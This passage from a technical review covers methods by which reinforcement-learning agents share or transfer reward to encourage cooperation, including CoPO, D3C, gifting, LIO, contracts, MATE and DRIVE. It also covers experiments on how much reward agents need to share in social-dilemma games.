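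Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, trained simulated vehicles to drive through a roundabout, an intersection, a tollgate, a bottleneck and a car park. In their method, CoPO, vehicle $i$ learns from

$$r_i^{c} = \cos(\omega)\, r_i + \sin(\omega)\, r_i^{\text{near}}$$

where $r_i^{\text{near}}$ is the average reward of the vehicles within a set distance. The angle $\omega$ is the coordination factor. At 0° a vehicle is selfish, at 90° it learns only from the neighbourhood's average, and at negative angles it gains when its neighbours do badly. Each vehicle draws its angle from a normal distribution, and CoPO learns the distribution's mean and spread.

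The update looks one learning step ahead. If a vehicle's policy parameters are $\theta$ and a step on the mixed reward turns them into $\theta'$, the gradient for the angle is

$$\nabla_{\omega} J = \nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta') \; \nabla_{\omega}\, \theta'$$

Here $J$ is the average reward of all the vehicles on the road. The first factor measures whether a change in what the vehicle learned would raise $J$, and the second measures how a different angle would have changed what it learned. Their product is a meta-gradient, a gradient taken through another learner's update. LToS drops the corresponding term, but CoPO, like LIO, can't, because its policies don't take the angle as an input.

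At the intersection, 79% of vehicles trained with CoPO reached their destination, compared with 60% of selfish learners. In the other four settings, the gain was 3 to 7 percentage points. Vehicles trained only on the average reward of all vehicles on the road never reached their destinations. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of linking one vehicle's behaviour to that average.

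Replacing the learned distribution with a fixed one centred on 0° reduced success by 6 to 26 points. But vehicles with angles near 0° are almost selfish, so this doesn't show that a learned angle beats a well-chosen fixed one. The comparison between LToS and tuned fixed shares is a stricter test.

CoPO's mixture is also much coarser than LToS's. The whole population has one distribution of angles, and a vehicle can't favour one neighbour over another. The mixture doesn't conserve reward either, since the two coefficients add up to 1.41 at 45°.

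### D3C: shares that change when things get worse

D3C uses the same sharing rule as LToS, so it conserves the total. It aims to reduce the price of anarchy. Calculating this ratio exactly would require finding both the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome, which is intractable in most games, so Gemp and colleagues derive an upper bound that holds close to the agents' current policies and split it into one part per agent. An agent's part grows when its own loss is rising.

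In the version for reinforcement learning, each agent changes its shares slightly in a random direction $a_i$, keeps them for $\tau$ training steps, and compares its average return with that of the previous trial. It then updates its original shares by

$$\log w_{ij} \leftarrow \log w_{ij} - \eta\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{G_{\text{before}} - G_{\text{trial}}}{\tau} + \epsilon\right) a_{ij}$$

and rescales them to sum to one. Here $\eta$ is a learning rate and $\epsilon$ a small constant. If the return fell, the agent moves its shares in the opposite direction to the trial. If the return clearly rose, it leaves them alone. Gemp and colleagues compare this to "win-stay, lose-shift", a successful strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

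However, the comparison mixes up two effects. Giving away more of a positive reward lowers an agent's return immediately, while any benefit from the recipient becoming more helpful comes later. The trial has to last long enough for that benefit to offset the loss.

The clearest example is a road network with four drivers. Two routes lead to the destination, and if two drivers take each route, everyone needs 65 minutes. When a link is added between the routes, each driver does better by using it whatever the others do, so all four use it and everyone needs 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or 1.23.

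These travel times arise if each route combines a 45-minute road with a road that takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it, and the link takes no time. From an even split, a driver who switches to the link saves 15 minutes but delays the two drivers on the other route by 10 minutes each. If drivers bear enough of one another's delays, they do not use the link. D3C agents, which here used exact gradients instead of random trials, came close to the 65-minute optimum.

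In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clear waste. Five D3C agents earned more than selfish learners and took turns cleaning. Agents trained directly on the group's total reward settled into fixed roles, with two always cleaning and earning nothing while the other three harvested.

D3C agents initially keep 99% of their reward and may share with anyone, so every agent has to broadcast its reward to all the others. Their shares change during training but don't depend on the current situation, whereas an LToS junction can share more at rush hour. Each D3C agent also judges its shares by its own return instead of by estimates of its neighbours' values. This brings D3C closer to the self-interested case, although Gemp and colleagues guarantee only that sharing conserves the total reward.

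### Why a selfish agent would pay

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, B loses 1 by cooperating and A gains 3. If A transfers 1.5 of its reward to B each time B cooperates, both are better off than if B defected. Any transfer between 1 and 3 would work.

This motive has limits. A has no incentive to cooperate itself unless B also pays A. A would also gain by stopping its payments once B has learned to cooperate, but B would then gradually learn to defect again. In a larger group that shares the benefit equally, as in the Symmetrical game, each agent may gain too little to justify paying B the 1 it needs to cooperate.

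Delayed benefits also make it hard for an agent to learn to transfer reward. Yang and colleagues point out that a transfer changes the recipient's behaviour only after many learning updates, usually over several episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what follows in the same episode, so the giver learns from the reward it loses but not from the later benefit.

### Gifts as actions

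*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) added a "give" action, which agents learned to use through standard Q-learning. Ten agents played Harvest, in which apples stop growing back if too many are picked. An agent could gather apples, fire a beam that removed others from the game for 25 steps, or give a reward of 1, split equally among the agents in front of it.

"Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" tests three ways for agents to give each other reward. In the zero-sum version, the giver loses what it gives, so the total reward stays the same. In the other two, the giver keeps its own reward and the gift adds to the total, but gifts are limited by a separate budget. That budget is either 40 per episode or 1 for every two apples collected.

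Without gifts, the agents went through a long collapse between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500. They recovered by removing one another from the game, which left fewer agents picking apples. Both budget versions collapsed in the same way. Agents with zero-sum gifts avoided the collapse and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

Generosity explains little of this. Agents in training sometimes act at random, so they were sometimes forced to give, and they lost 1 unit of reward whenever another agent stood in front of them. Lupu and Precup believe that the agents learned early to aim the beam partly to avoid this loss, and so could already control the number of active agents when apples ran short. With both beams switched off, these agents became greedy more slowly, which suggests some restraint as well. But in all three versions, deliberate giving had almost stopped by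 the end of training.

The agents couldn't return favours because they couldn't tell one another apart. Lupu and Precup cite a condition from evolutionary biology that reciprocal altruism requires a way to identify cheaters.

Gifts look more promising where cooperation is already an equilibrium. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, found that gifting helped selfish agents reach the better equilibrium in risky coordination games, a class that includes Stag Hunt. Once the agents reach that equilibrium, the gifts can stop because neither agent gains by leaving it, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma the gifts have to continue to sustain cooperation.

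Researchers also use "gifting" for schemes in which giving is not a separate action. In *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026), agents choose whether to give a gift in addition to taking their normal action, so giving doesn't use up a turn. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses "zero-sum gifting" to mean the same weighted rule as in LToS, with weights that each agent infers from its social relationships.

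### LIO: learning what to pay for

LIO deals with the timing problem by separating the rewards agents give each other from their actions. Each agent has an incentive function, a neural network that takes the agent's observation and the other agents' actions and outputs a reward $p_{ij}$ for each other agent. These rewards can't be negative, and the designer sets their maximum.

Training alternates between recipients and givers. The agents first play an episode and update their policies on environment rewards plus payments received. They then play another episode with the new policies, and each giver adjusts its incentive function to maximise

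$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r_i^{\,t}\Big] - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{j\neq i} p_{ij}^{\,t}$$

The first term is the giver's environment return in the new episode, after the rewards it gave have had their effect. The second is a penalty for giving those rewards in the old episode, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$.

Only the incentive function learns from this cost, so the reward an agent gives to others adds to the total reward from which the policies learn. Gemp and colleagues object that the source of this extra reward in LIO and similar methods is unexplained.

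In the Escape Room game, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only while another agent pulls a lever and loses 1 for doing so. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best total of 9, with the agent at the door giving reward to the one at the lever. Ordinary learners with added "give" actions sometimes did so too, but their results varied widely between runs. In Cleanup with two agents, the harvester gave reward to the cleaner. Late in training it also began to reward shots that missed the waste, probably because its actual partner no longer missed and it had lost the ability to tell hits from misses.

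Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if they can calculate their gradients exactly. When they paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, however, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating and defected itself. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from using incentives to exploit others.

LIO also requires a giver to observe the other agents' actions and to know or estimate their observations and rewards, so that it can model how they learn. Yang and colleagues tested agents that build such models, and in the Escape Room these agents succeeded but learned more slowly.

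### Traded shares and contracts

An agent that can stop sharing its reward at any time is an unreliable partner. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) compared voluntary sharing with trades that need both agents' consent, using a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

In the voluntary version, both agents chose in every round whether to pool their rewards, at the same time as they chose whether to cooperate. They learned to defect. If both pooled and cooperated, either could gain by withdrawing from the pool and defecting in the same move. Mutual defection without sharing is the only outcome from which neither gains by switching to another action. Defection without sharing isn't quite dominant, although Kölle and colleagues call it that, because an agent whose partner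 shares and defects does better to share and cooperate (−1.5 instead of −2).

In the trading version, each agent starts with 100% of its own reward, and the two swap equal shares only if both want to. Both must also agree to swap back, so an agent can't withdraw on its own just before it defects. The agents first moved towards mutual defection but eventually learned to cooperate. When they traded in steps of 10%, they ended up with around 40% of their own reward, although anything below two thirds would have been enough according to the two-player threshold.

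Agents have more reason to swap shares in their rewards than to give reward away. If two agents earn the same amount, neither loses anything at the time of the swap, and both gain once it changes their behaviour. The swap also leaves the total reward unchanged. But all shares trade at the same price, so an agent that earns much more than its partner would lose by an equal swap unless cooperation made up for the loss. Kölle and colleagues suggest adding a broker that sets prices.

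A contract can be more selective than reward sharing because it can attach a payment to particular behaviour. Suppose A and B agree that whoever defects pays the other 2. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 2 instead of 4, and cooperating with a defector brings 2 instead of 0. Cooperation becomes dominant, and if both cooperate, neither pays. Each has a reason to sign because it expects 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

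Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, prove that if agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts in a fully observed Markov game, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the agents' strategies remain best responses from every point in the game onwards. They also report practical problems in learning to use contracts and propose a training method, MOCA, to deal with them.

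The theorem requires full observation, which a network of neighbours lacks. Somebody also has to detect breaches and enforce payment.

### MATE: tokens of a fixed size

Agents can also follow a fixed procedure for rewarding one another instead of learning how much reward to send. Phan and colleagues (2024) describe one such procedure, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE). An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends each neighbour a token worth $x$. The neighbour adds $x$ to its reward and checks whether it is now also doing at least as well as it expected. If so, it sends back $+x$, and if not, $-x$.

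In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the first section, this produces the following rewards:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 + 2x, 3 + 2x | x, 4 − x |
| **A defects** | 4 − x, x | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if $3 + 2x \ge 4 - x$ and $x \ge 1$, so a token value of $x = 1$ is just enough. A lone defector in effect transfers reward to the cooperating agent. When both agents cooperate, neither loses reward, and the exchange adds $4x$ to their combined reward.

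MATE takes few resources to run because an agent needs to observe only its own reward and the tokens it receives. Its weakness is that the size of the token has to suit the payoffs. If all the payoffs in the game were ten times as large, a token of 1 would leave 32 for mutual cooperation and 39 for defecting against a cooperator, so agents would still gain by defecting.

*MEDIATE* (2024) treats MATE's preset token as a central limitation and aims to remove that limitation. In *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026), agents share signals of how much they are improving and penalise themselves for inequality. With four agents, this version learned faster than MATE and did better on several other measures.

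### DRIVE: tokens that scale with the rewards

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes DRIVE, a method that replaces the fixed token with a difference between rewards. DRIVE also works by request and response, and some of its developers had worked on MATE.

After each step, agent $i$ calculates its advantage, which is its reward plus the discounted value of its new situation, minus the value of the old one. If this is zero or more, the step went at least as well as expected, and the agent sends its reward $r_i$ to all its neighbours as a request. Each neighbour $j$ subtracts that number from its own average reward $\bar r_j$ so far in the current training epoch (a batch of episodes between updates), and sends back the difference:

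$$\Delta_{ij} = \bar r_j - r_i$$

A negative response means that the requester has just earned more than the neighbour usually does. Agent $i$ then learns from

$$r_i^{\text{DRIVE}} = r_i - \min_j \Delta_{ji} + \min_j \Delta_{ij}$$

The first minimum covers the responses that agent $i$ sent to its neighbours, and the second covers those it received. Either minimum is zero if there were no such responses.

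Suppose A keeps defecting against B, which keeps cooperating. A earns 4 per round and B earns 0, so B's average is also 0. A sends the request 4, and B responds with 0 − 4 = −4. A's shaped reward is 4 − 4 = 0, and B's is 0 + 4 = 4. The exchange has swapped their payoffs. When both cooperate or both defect, the differences are zero and nothing changes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
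| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 3 against a cooperator, where defecting would earn 0, and 4 against a defector, where defecting would earn 1. Cooperation is therefore the dominant strategy, and the same transfer makes it dominant in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

The formula has a simple consequence that helps to explain this. If an agent sends a request and receives none, its own reward cancels out:

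$$r_i + \min_j\,(\bar r_j - r_i) = \min_j\, \bar r_j$$

An agent learns from the average reward of its worst-off neighbour, so the table describes sustained behaviour. If A defects once after long cooperation, B's average is still close to 3, so A gets about 3 and neither gains nor loses. A's reward falls towards 0 only as continued defection lowers B's average. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that agents react to systematic exploitation and not to one unlucky step.

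The exchange conserves the total reward with two agents but may not with more. If A's defection leaves two neighbours at 0, A loses 4 once, but each neighbour gains 4. Because the exchange uses the minimum, the penalty for defecting doesn't shrink as the group grows, as it would under equal sharing.

### Shifted and rescaled rewards

Suppose that every reward $r$ changes to $c\,r + b$, with $c$ greater than zero. The shift $b$ cancels in each difference, and the factor $c$ multiplies it, so the shaped reward changes in exactly the same way:

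$$r_i^{\text{DRIVE}} \rightarrow c\, r_i^{\text{DRIVE}} + b$$

The order of the payoffs in the table stays the same, and cooperation remains dominant. For longer games, Altmann and colleagues also normalise returns in each epoch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes $b$ and $c$, so the policy updates don't change.

The proof requires $b$ and $c$ to be the same for all agents throughout an epoch, so it does not cover some of the cases that motivate the method, such as a fault in one agent's sensor. An agent whose sensor doubled its rewards would look like an exploiter to its neighbours.

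Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with MATE, LIO and inequity aversion, in which an agent's reward falls when it earns less or more than others. They did 20 runs per method, using a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, Harvest with twelve agents, and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

When rewards stayed the same, DRIVE had little advantage over MATE. Both did better than the other methods in the coin games and Harvest, though DRIVE was slightly ahead with four coin collectors and MATE was slightly ahead in Harvest. DRIVE's advantage was larger when rewards changed during training. Its results hardly changed when rewards grew steadily, shrank towards zero or rose in steps. When rewards oscillated, its agents cooperated less whenever rewards came close to zero, but then recovered. MATE got worse in every case except steady growth in Harvest, and sometimes did worse than agents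 with no incentives. LIO did about as well as with unchanged rewards when there were four coin collectors, but got considerably worse in the other games.

These failures are partly due to fixed settings. MATE's token remained at 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LIO agents could give at most 3 for cooperation, but the stepwise change made rewards at least ten times as large, raising the gain from defecting against a cooperator from 1 to at least 10. No incentive within LIO's limit could offset that gain. The results therefore show the harm from not retuning these methods when rewards change, a problem DRIVE is designed to address.

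The comparison with inequity aversion is less informative because its penalty for earning more than others was too weak even before the rewards changed. The penalty was 5% of the difference, but in this Prisoner's Dilemma it would have to be at least a third to remove the gain from defecting against a cooperator.

### What DRIVE leaves open

Altmann and colleagues state that they prove incentive alignment but not convergence. Their theorem shows that cooperation is each agent's best choice under the shaped rewards, but not that agents learning at the same time will find it. They extend the result to networks in which each pair of neighbours plays a Prisoner's Dilemma and runs its own exchange. The algorithm they tested instead takes a minimum across all neighbours, so the extension doesn't directly cover it.

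DRIVE also needs honest participants. A defector that sends no request receives no penalty, and keeps its reward of 4 while its victim gets 0. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent forgoes the benefits of the exchange, but in this example the exchange offers it none. A neighbour that reports a false difference can penalise an agent that did nothing wrong. If requesters are honest, one truthful neighbour with a lower average reward is enough to penalise a defector.

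DRIVE is limited when agents have rival owners, because the exchange changes only the rewards the agents learn from. A still collects 4 from the environment when it defects, and an owner who cares about that 4 would rather switch the exchange off. Somebody therefore has to enforce the exchange, as with a contract. LToS assumes a common designer, so this problem does not arise.

| Scheme | Who pays | Total reward | What agents must observe or someone must enforce |
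|---|---|---|---|
| LToS | The agent that shares | Conserved | Neighbours' observations, rewards, weights and gradients; a common designer |
| CoPO | Nobody | Not conserved | Nearby agents' rewards, plus everyone's average in training |
| D3C | The agent that shares | Conserved | All agents' rewards |
| Zero-sum gifts | The giver | Conserved | Which agents are in range |
| Gifts from a budget | Nobody | Rises | Which agents are in range; a limit on the budget |
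| LIO | The giver's incentive function, but not its policy | Rises | Others' actions and how they learn |
| Traded shares | Both, by equal swaps | Conserved | Consent to every trade; shares that both honour |
| Contracts | Whoever the contract names | Conserved if payments go from one agent to another | Full observation for the theorem; enforcement |
| MATE | A lone defector; nobody if all cooperate | Rises when agents cooperate | Tokens; honest replies and a suitable token size |
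| DRIVE | The agent that earns more than its neighbours | Conserved for two agents, not always for more | Neighbours' rewards; honest requests and responses |

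## When sharing reward helps cooperation and when it does not

Reward transfers give agents a reason to help one another, so they are useful only if agents lack such a reason. Poor performance alone doesn't show that agents lack one, because they can also do badly by failing to learn. The best evidence comes from experiments that vary how much reward agents share and keep the rest of the game fixed.

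### Measuring the threshold in longer games

In their 2025 study, Willis and colleagues estimated the thresholds in games too complex for a payoff table by training agents to play them. They used three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. In Commons Harvest, overpicking destroys the apple patches, and in Clean Up, apples grow only if agents clean a river. These two games had seven agents each, and the third, Externality Mushrooms, had five.

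Each agent learned its own policy with PPO, a policy-gradient method. The researchers first trained one selfish agent alone, then added others until the game was full. Next, they lowered the share of its own reward that each agent kept, in nine steps, and continued training at each step. They started from selfish policies because, if even these become cooperative, cooperation is probably the only outcome that learning can settle on.

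They defined the steps by the ratio $R$ of the weight an agent puts on its own reward to the weight it puts on one other agent's. In a group of $n$ agents that split rewards equally, the retained share is $R/(R+n-1)$. With seven agents, a ratio of 1:1 therefore means keeping 1/7, which is a team reward. The average total rewards near the thresholds were:

| Ratio | Retained share | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
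|---|---|---|---|
| 5:1 | 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 3:1 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 5:2 | 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 2:1 | 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 5:3 | 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 4:3 | 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

The estimated threshold is the largest share whose total isn't significantly below the best total. It lies between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up.

The result for Commons Harvest is clear, since the total reward nearly doubles when the share agents keep falls from 0.33 to 0.29. In Clean Up, a share of 0.29 scored about 10% below the best, with a p-value of 0.06. Willis and colleagues counted this as worse because their cut-off was 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the threshold in Clean Up would fall in the same range as in Commons Harvest. They ran only five seeds, so the test can miss moderate differences. Because any share that isn't significantly worse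 passes, the method can overestimate how much agents may keep.

In the formula for equal splitting, the ratio at the threshold equals the harm a defector does to others divided by its own gain. By this formula, selfish behaviour in Commons Harvest harms the other agents 2.5 to 3 times as much as it benefits the selfish agent, and 2 to 2.5 times as much in Clean Up. These estimates are rough, because the formula was derived for a single choice between two actions.

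In recordings of Clean Up before reward sharing, three agents cleaned at the start of an episode, left to harvest as soon as apples appeared, and returned to cleaning only when the apples ran out. With sharing, one of them cleaned full time, picked no apples, and got its reward from its share of the others' harvest.

Willis and colleagues then trained new agents that had only learned the game alone. Selfish agents again failed to cooperate. Agents trained at the threshold and agents with a team reward both cooperated, and those at the threshold did best in both games. Agents that kept slightly more of their own reward than the threshold also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. New agents may therefore need to share less than agents that first have to unlearn selfish behaviour.

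The researchers suggest that agents at the threshold did better than those with a team reward because a larger stake in their own results made credit assignment easier and idleness less likely. They didn't test this explanation.

### Agents that already have a reason to help

In Externality Mushrooms, performance fell slightly as agents shared more reward. Even a selfish agent does better by eating green mushrooms than red ones, so the game is not a true dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 split equally among all five agents, so eating green instead of red immediately earns an agent 0.6 less. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later, when the others eat the new ones.

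To check whether the game was a social dilemma, the researchers mixed cooperative and selfish policies in every proportion. Total reward was highest with one selfish agent, so the game did not meet the requirement that each act of cooperation raise the total. Yet agents trained with all five players from the start ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little. They had failed to discover a benefit that arrives many steps later, which can look like a social dilemma but is a problem that sharing reward doesn't solve.

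More recently, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four copies of a small language model that could send one another messages. Under the team reward, all four earned a reward if at least one succeeded. Under the individual reward, each earned one only for its own success. In both cases, successful agents earned slightly less if the team generated more text.

In the first task, each agent received a private number, and an agent succeeded by listing all four numbers in order. Teams trained on the team reward solved 93% of the test problems, compared with 13% for teams trained on individual rewards. Both had started at 2%. Sending a number helps only the sender's teammates, so agents trained on individual rewards gained nothing by doing it. As training went on, more and more of these agents read their messages before sending anything, and many never sent their number.

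In the second task, the agents searched a maze of 391 rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone. The success rate was 90% with the team reward and 91% with individual rewards, not a significant difference. Jha and colleagues explain that there is no conflict here because teammates' reports help each agent find the exit.

The maze result is weaker evidence than this suggests. The episode ended when the first agent reached the exit, so at most one agent could earn the individual reward, and an agent that sent a helpful report could lose its own chance of earning it. Both teams had also begun by imitating demonstrations in which agents reported dead ends, and both solved 85% of the mazes before reinforcement learning started. Agents with individual rewards may have kept reporting dead ends only because 200 training updates didn't remove the behaviour. The number task had no demonstrations,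 so its result shows that individual rewards can stop agents from learning to communicate. The maze result shows only that individual rewards don't always destroy communication that already works.

The study has one training run per condition, and its six seeds vary only the evaluation. It compares a full team reward with no sharing, so it doesn't test partial shares or shares that agents learn. Sending a number takes only a few words of text, so a small share of teammates' reward should in principle be enough to make sending it worthwhile.

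### Why sharing more can make learning harder

In 2005, Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that learning from a team reward alone becomes slow in large groups. Suppose each of $n$ agents has two actions, one that earns it 1 and one that earns it 0, and no agent affects another. If the agents see their own rewards, one trial is enough for all of them to find the right action. If they see only the average, each trial gives them one of $n+1$ possible numbers, while there are $2^n$ possible combinations of right actions. To come close to the best result, any learning method then needs at least

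$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n - 1.39}{\ln(n+1)}$$

trials in the worst case. This is 7 trials for 100 agents and about 2,800 for 100,000.

Bagnell and Ng also show that if a learner sees every local reward, the number of trials it needs grows only with the logarithm of $n$, provided that each agent directly affects only a few neighbours and the agents explore thoroughly. The learner in this proof uses the separate rewards to model the whole network, then chooses the policy with the highest total reward, rather than selfishly maximising one agent's reward. The advantage comes from seeing the rewards separately. Reward sharing loses some of this advantage by adding several rewards into one number, while the k-hop methods preserve it by adding up the agents' value estimates instead of their rewards.

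In one of Bagnell and Ng's experiments, each agent decides when to reboot a computer in a ring, where a failure makes neighbouring computers more likely to fail. A simple policy-gradient learner with local rewards needed about the same number of examples for every group size, up to more than 100 agents. With the team reward, the number of examples grew roughly in proportion to the group's size. They caution that the local learner isn't guaranteed to find the best cooperative policy.

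Partial sharing lies between these extremes, and a simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Take seven agents that split what they share equally. Dividing an agent's shaped reward by its retained share, which doesn't change which action looks best, gives

$$r_i + \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

If all seven rewards fluctuate independently by the same amount, the variance of their weighted sum is proportional to $1 + 6/R^2$. The number of tries an agent needs to tell two actions apart is proportional to this variance divided by the square of the difference in the sum's expected value between the two actions.

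Consider two things an agent might have to learn. One is a skill that raises its own reward by 1 and affects nobody else. The other is to cooperate, which costs it 1 and gains the others 3 in total, so that the difference is $3/R - 1$. Relative to learning the skill from its own reward alone, the numbers of tries are:

| Ratio | Retained share | To learn the skill | To learn to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
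| Own reward only | 1 | 1 | Never |
| 3:1 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Never |
| 5:2 | 0.29 | 2.0 | 49 |
| 2:1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1:1 (team reward) | 0.14 | 7 | 1.8 |

A team reward makes cooperation easiest to learn but the skill hardest. Just below the threshold, the skill takes only twice as many tries as it would for a selfish agent, but the gain from cooperating is so small that the agent can hardly detect it. The best share therefore depends on whether the skill or cooperation is harder to learn in a given game. Real rewards don't fluctuate independently, and a good critic removes some of the noise, so the figures show only the direction of each effect.

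Results for simulated drones fit this account. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* reports that a shared reward gave weaker results in larger groups, as mentioned earlier, and that the gap between shared and individual rewards was smaller where tasks were dense and drones received rewards often.

### Idle agents

Under a team reward, an agent that contributes almost nothing receives the same credit as the rest. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of teams of language models, lists this among five recurring failures. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes such "lazy agents" as a persistent problem in older multi-agent learning as well.

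A team reward alone gives an agent no reason to be idle, since the agent gains whenever its work raises the total. An agent may be idle because noise hides its contribution from it, or because the work has a downside that only it bears. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) analyses a collaborative game in which both players are in the same position. In two of the game's three equilibria, one player does much less than the other. These two equilibria disappear if the players are cautious enough about what their partner might do.

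However, idleness isn't always harmful. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues found that seven agents with a team reward would all have earned more if one had followed the policy it learned alone while the other six stood in an empty corner.

### Partial sharing against full sharing

The most direct comparison comes from Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*. They trained six agents in Cleanup, divided into three pairs. Each agent learned from a mixture of its own reward, its pair's average and the average of all six. The researchers tried 21 mixtures with eight seeds each. Converted into sharing weights, four of them are:

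| Weight on own / pair / everyone | Agent keeps | Partner gets | Each other agent gets | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% | 230.3 |
| 0.2 / 0 / 0.8 | 33% | 13% | 13% | 305.5 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 / 0 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 249.8 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 299.4 |

Agents that kept a third of their reward did 33% better than agents that shared everything equally, and fully selfish agents did worst. With equal sharing, four agents typically cleaned and two picked apples. The cleaners received so much from the two pickers that they had little reason to learn to pick. Keeping slightly more of their own harvest led two of the cleaners to pick apples instead, and the remaining two cleaned enough to keep the apples growing.

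An agent that keeps 33% in this group weights its own reward and another agent's at a ratio of 5:2, at the edge of the range Willis and colleagues later found for Clean Up. The match may be partly coincidence, because Radke and colleagues varied the weights in steps of 0.2 and the two versions of the game differ.

In the last row of the table, agents shared only with their partner and could keep 60% of their reward. Two of the three pairs typically divided into a cleaner and a picker, with the picker sharing the reward from its harvest with the cleaner. An agent can therefore keep much more of its reward if it shares with a particular partner, even in a game where cleaning benefits everybody.

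These figures probably overstate the advantage somewhat, because the researchers picked the best of 21 mixtures after seeing the results. The runs also seem to have varied. In the typical run with partial sharing, four pickers collected about 600 apples each, an average of about 400 across all six agents. If 305.5 is the average over all eight runs, some runs must have gone much worse.

*Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) reports that small teams in Cleanup learned a better division of labour by sharing reward only among themselves. Similarly, *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) concludes from theory and experiments that large teams do worse than smaller ones because credit assignment becomes harder.

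Full sharing works best when there is no skill to learn. Radke, Larson and Brecht also had 25 agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs, where agents only choose whether to cooperate or defect. No mixture beat full sharing in this game. Agents that shared only within teams of five still learned to cooperate in five of nine versions of the game, although defecting was the better choice in eight of the nine. This adds to the evidence, here from reinforcement learners, that the thresholds are sufficient but not necessary for cooperation.

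Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, also found that some selfishness helps a team, but they studied a different kind. Each agent has a preferred way of doing the task, and a reward for acting that way replaces part of the team reward. Four predators that put weights of 9% to 35% on the team reward caught their prey more than twice as fast as the strongest baseline. In a task where four agents each play one note of a chord, the best mixture of the two rewards scored more than three times as high as the team reward alone.

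The predators' team reward came only at the end of an episode, while their preferences guided every step. Three of the four available preferences were also for strategies that could already catch the prey. Both facts explain much of the gain. However, a mixture of the team reward and a preference for random actions also did better than the team reward alone. The study supports the view that a frequent individual signal speeds up learning, but it doesn't show how much of its environment reward an agent should keep.

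Some evidence also favours plain team rewards. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains a team of language models on one collective reward, cites earlier work in which agents trained on a team reward alone matched methods with elaborate credit assignment on StarCraft benchmarks. Those agents shared one set of policy parameters, as did the four agents of Jha and colleagues. Sharing parameters lets every agent's experience improve the same policy, which may offset some of the noise. Each LToS agent has its own parameters, so these results may not apply to LToS. They also do not apply to every large network, since a team reward caused much longer waits across Zhao and Li's 196 junctions.

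### When an agent can't prevent the loss

Agents must also be able to influence the rewards they receive from others. In *Sharing is caring*, Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026) trained a factory and a retailer that buys from it, each with its own policy. In one version, each firm was rewarded only for its own profit. In the other, each was also penalised when its partner ran out of stock. The penalty was a seventh of the partner's shortage cost, so this is the earlier additive rule with $a = 1/7$, applied only to shortage costs. Neither firm transferred any reward to the other.

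The factory could also tell the retailer how much stock it held. It stayed silent, told the truth, lied, or chose among these. The table gives the two firms' combined reward, averaged over ten runs, without the extra penalties:

| Factory's reports | High demand, own profit | High demand, with penalty | Low demand, own profit | Low demand, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,323 | 1,262 | −52 | 8 |
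| True | 1,317 | 1,195 | −119 | 22 |
| False | 1,335 | 1,312 | −145 | −145 |
| Mixed | 1,311 | 1,288 | −128 | −55 |

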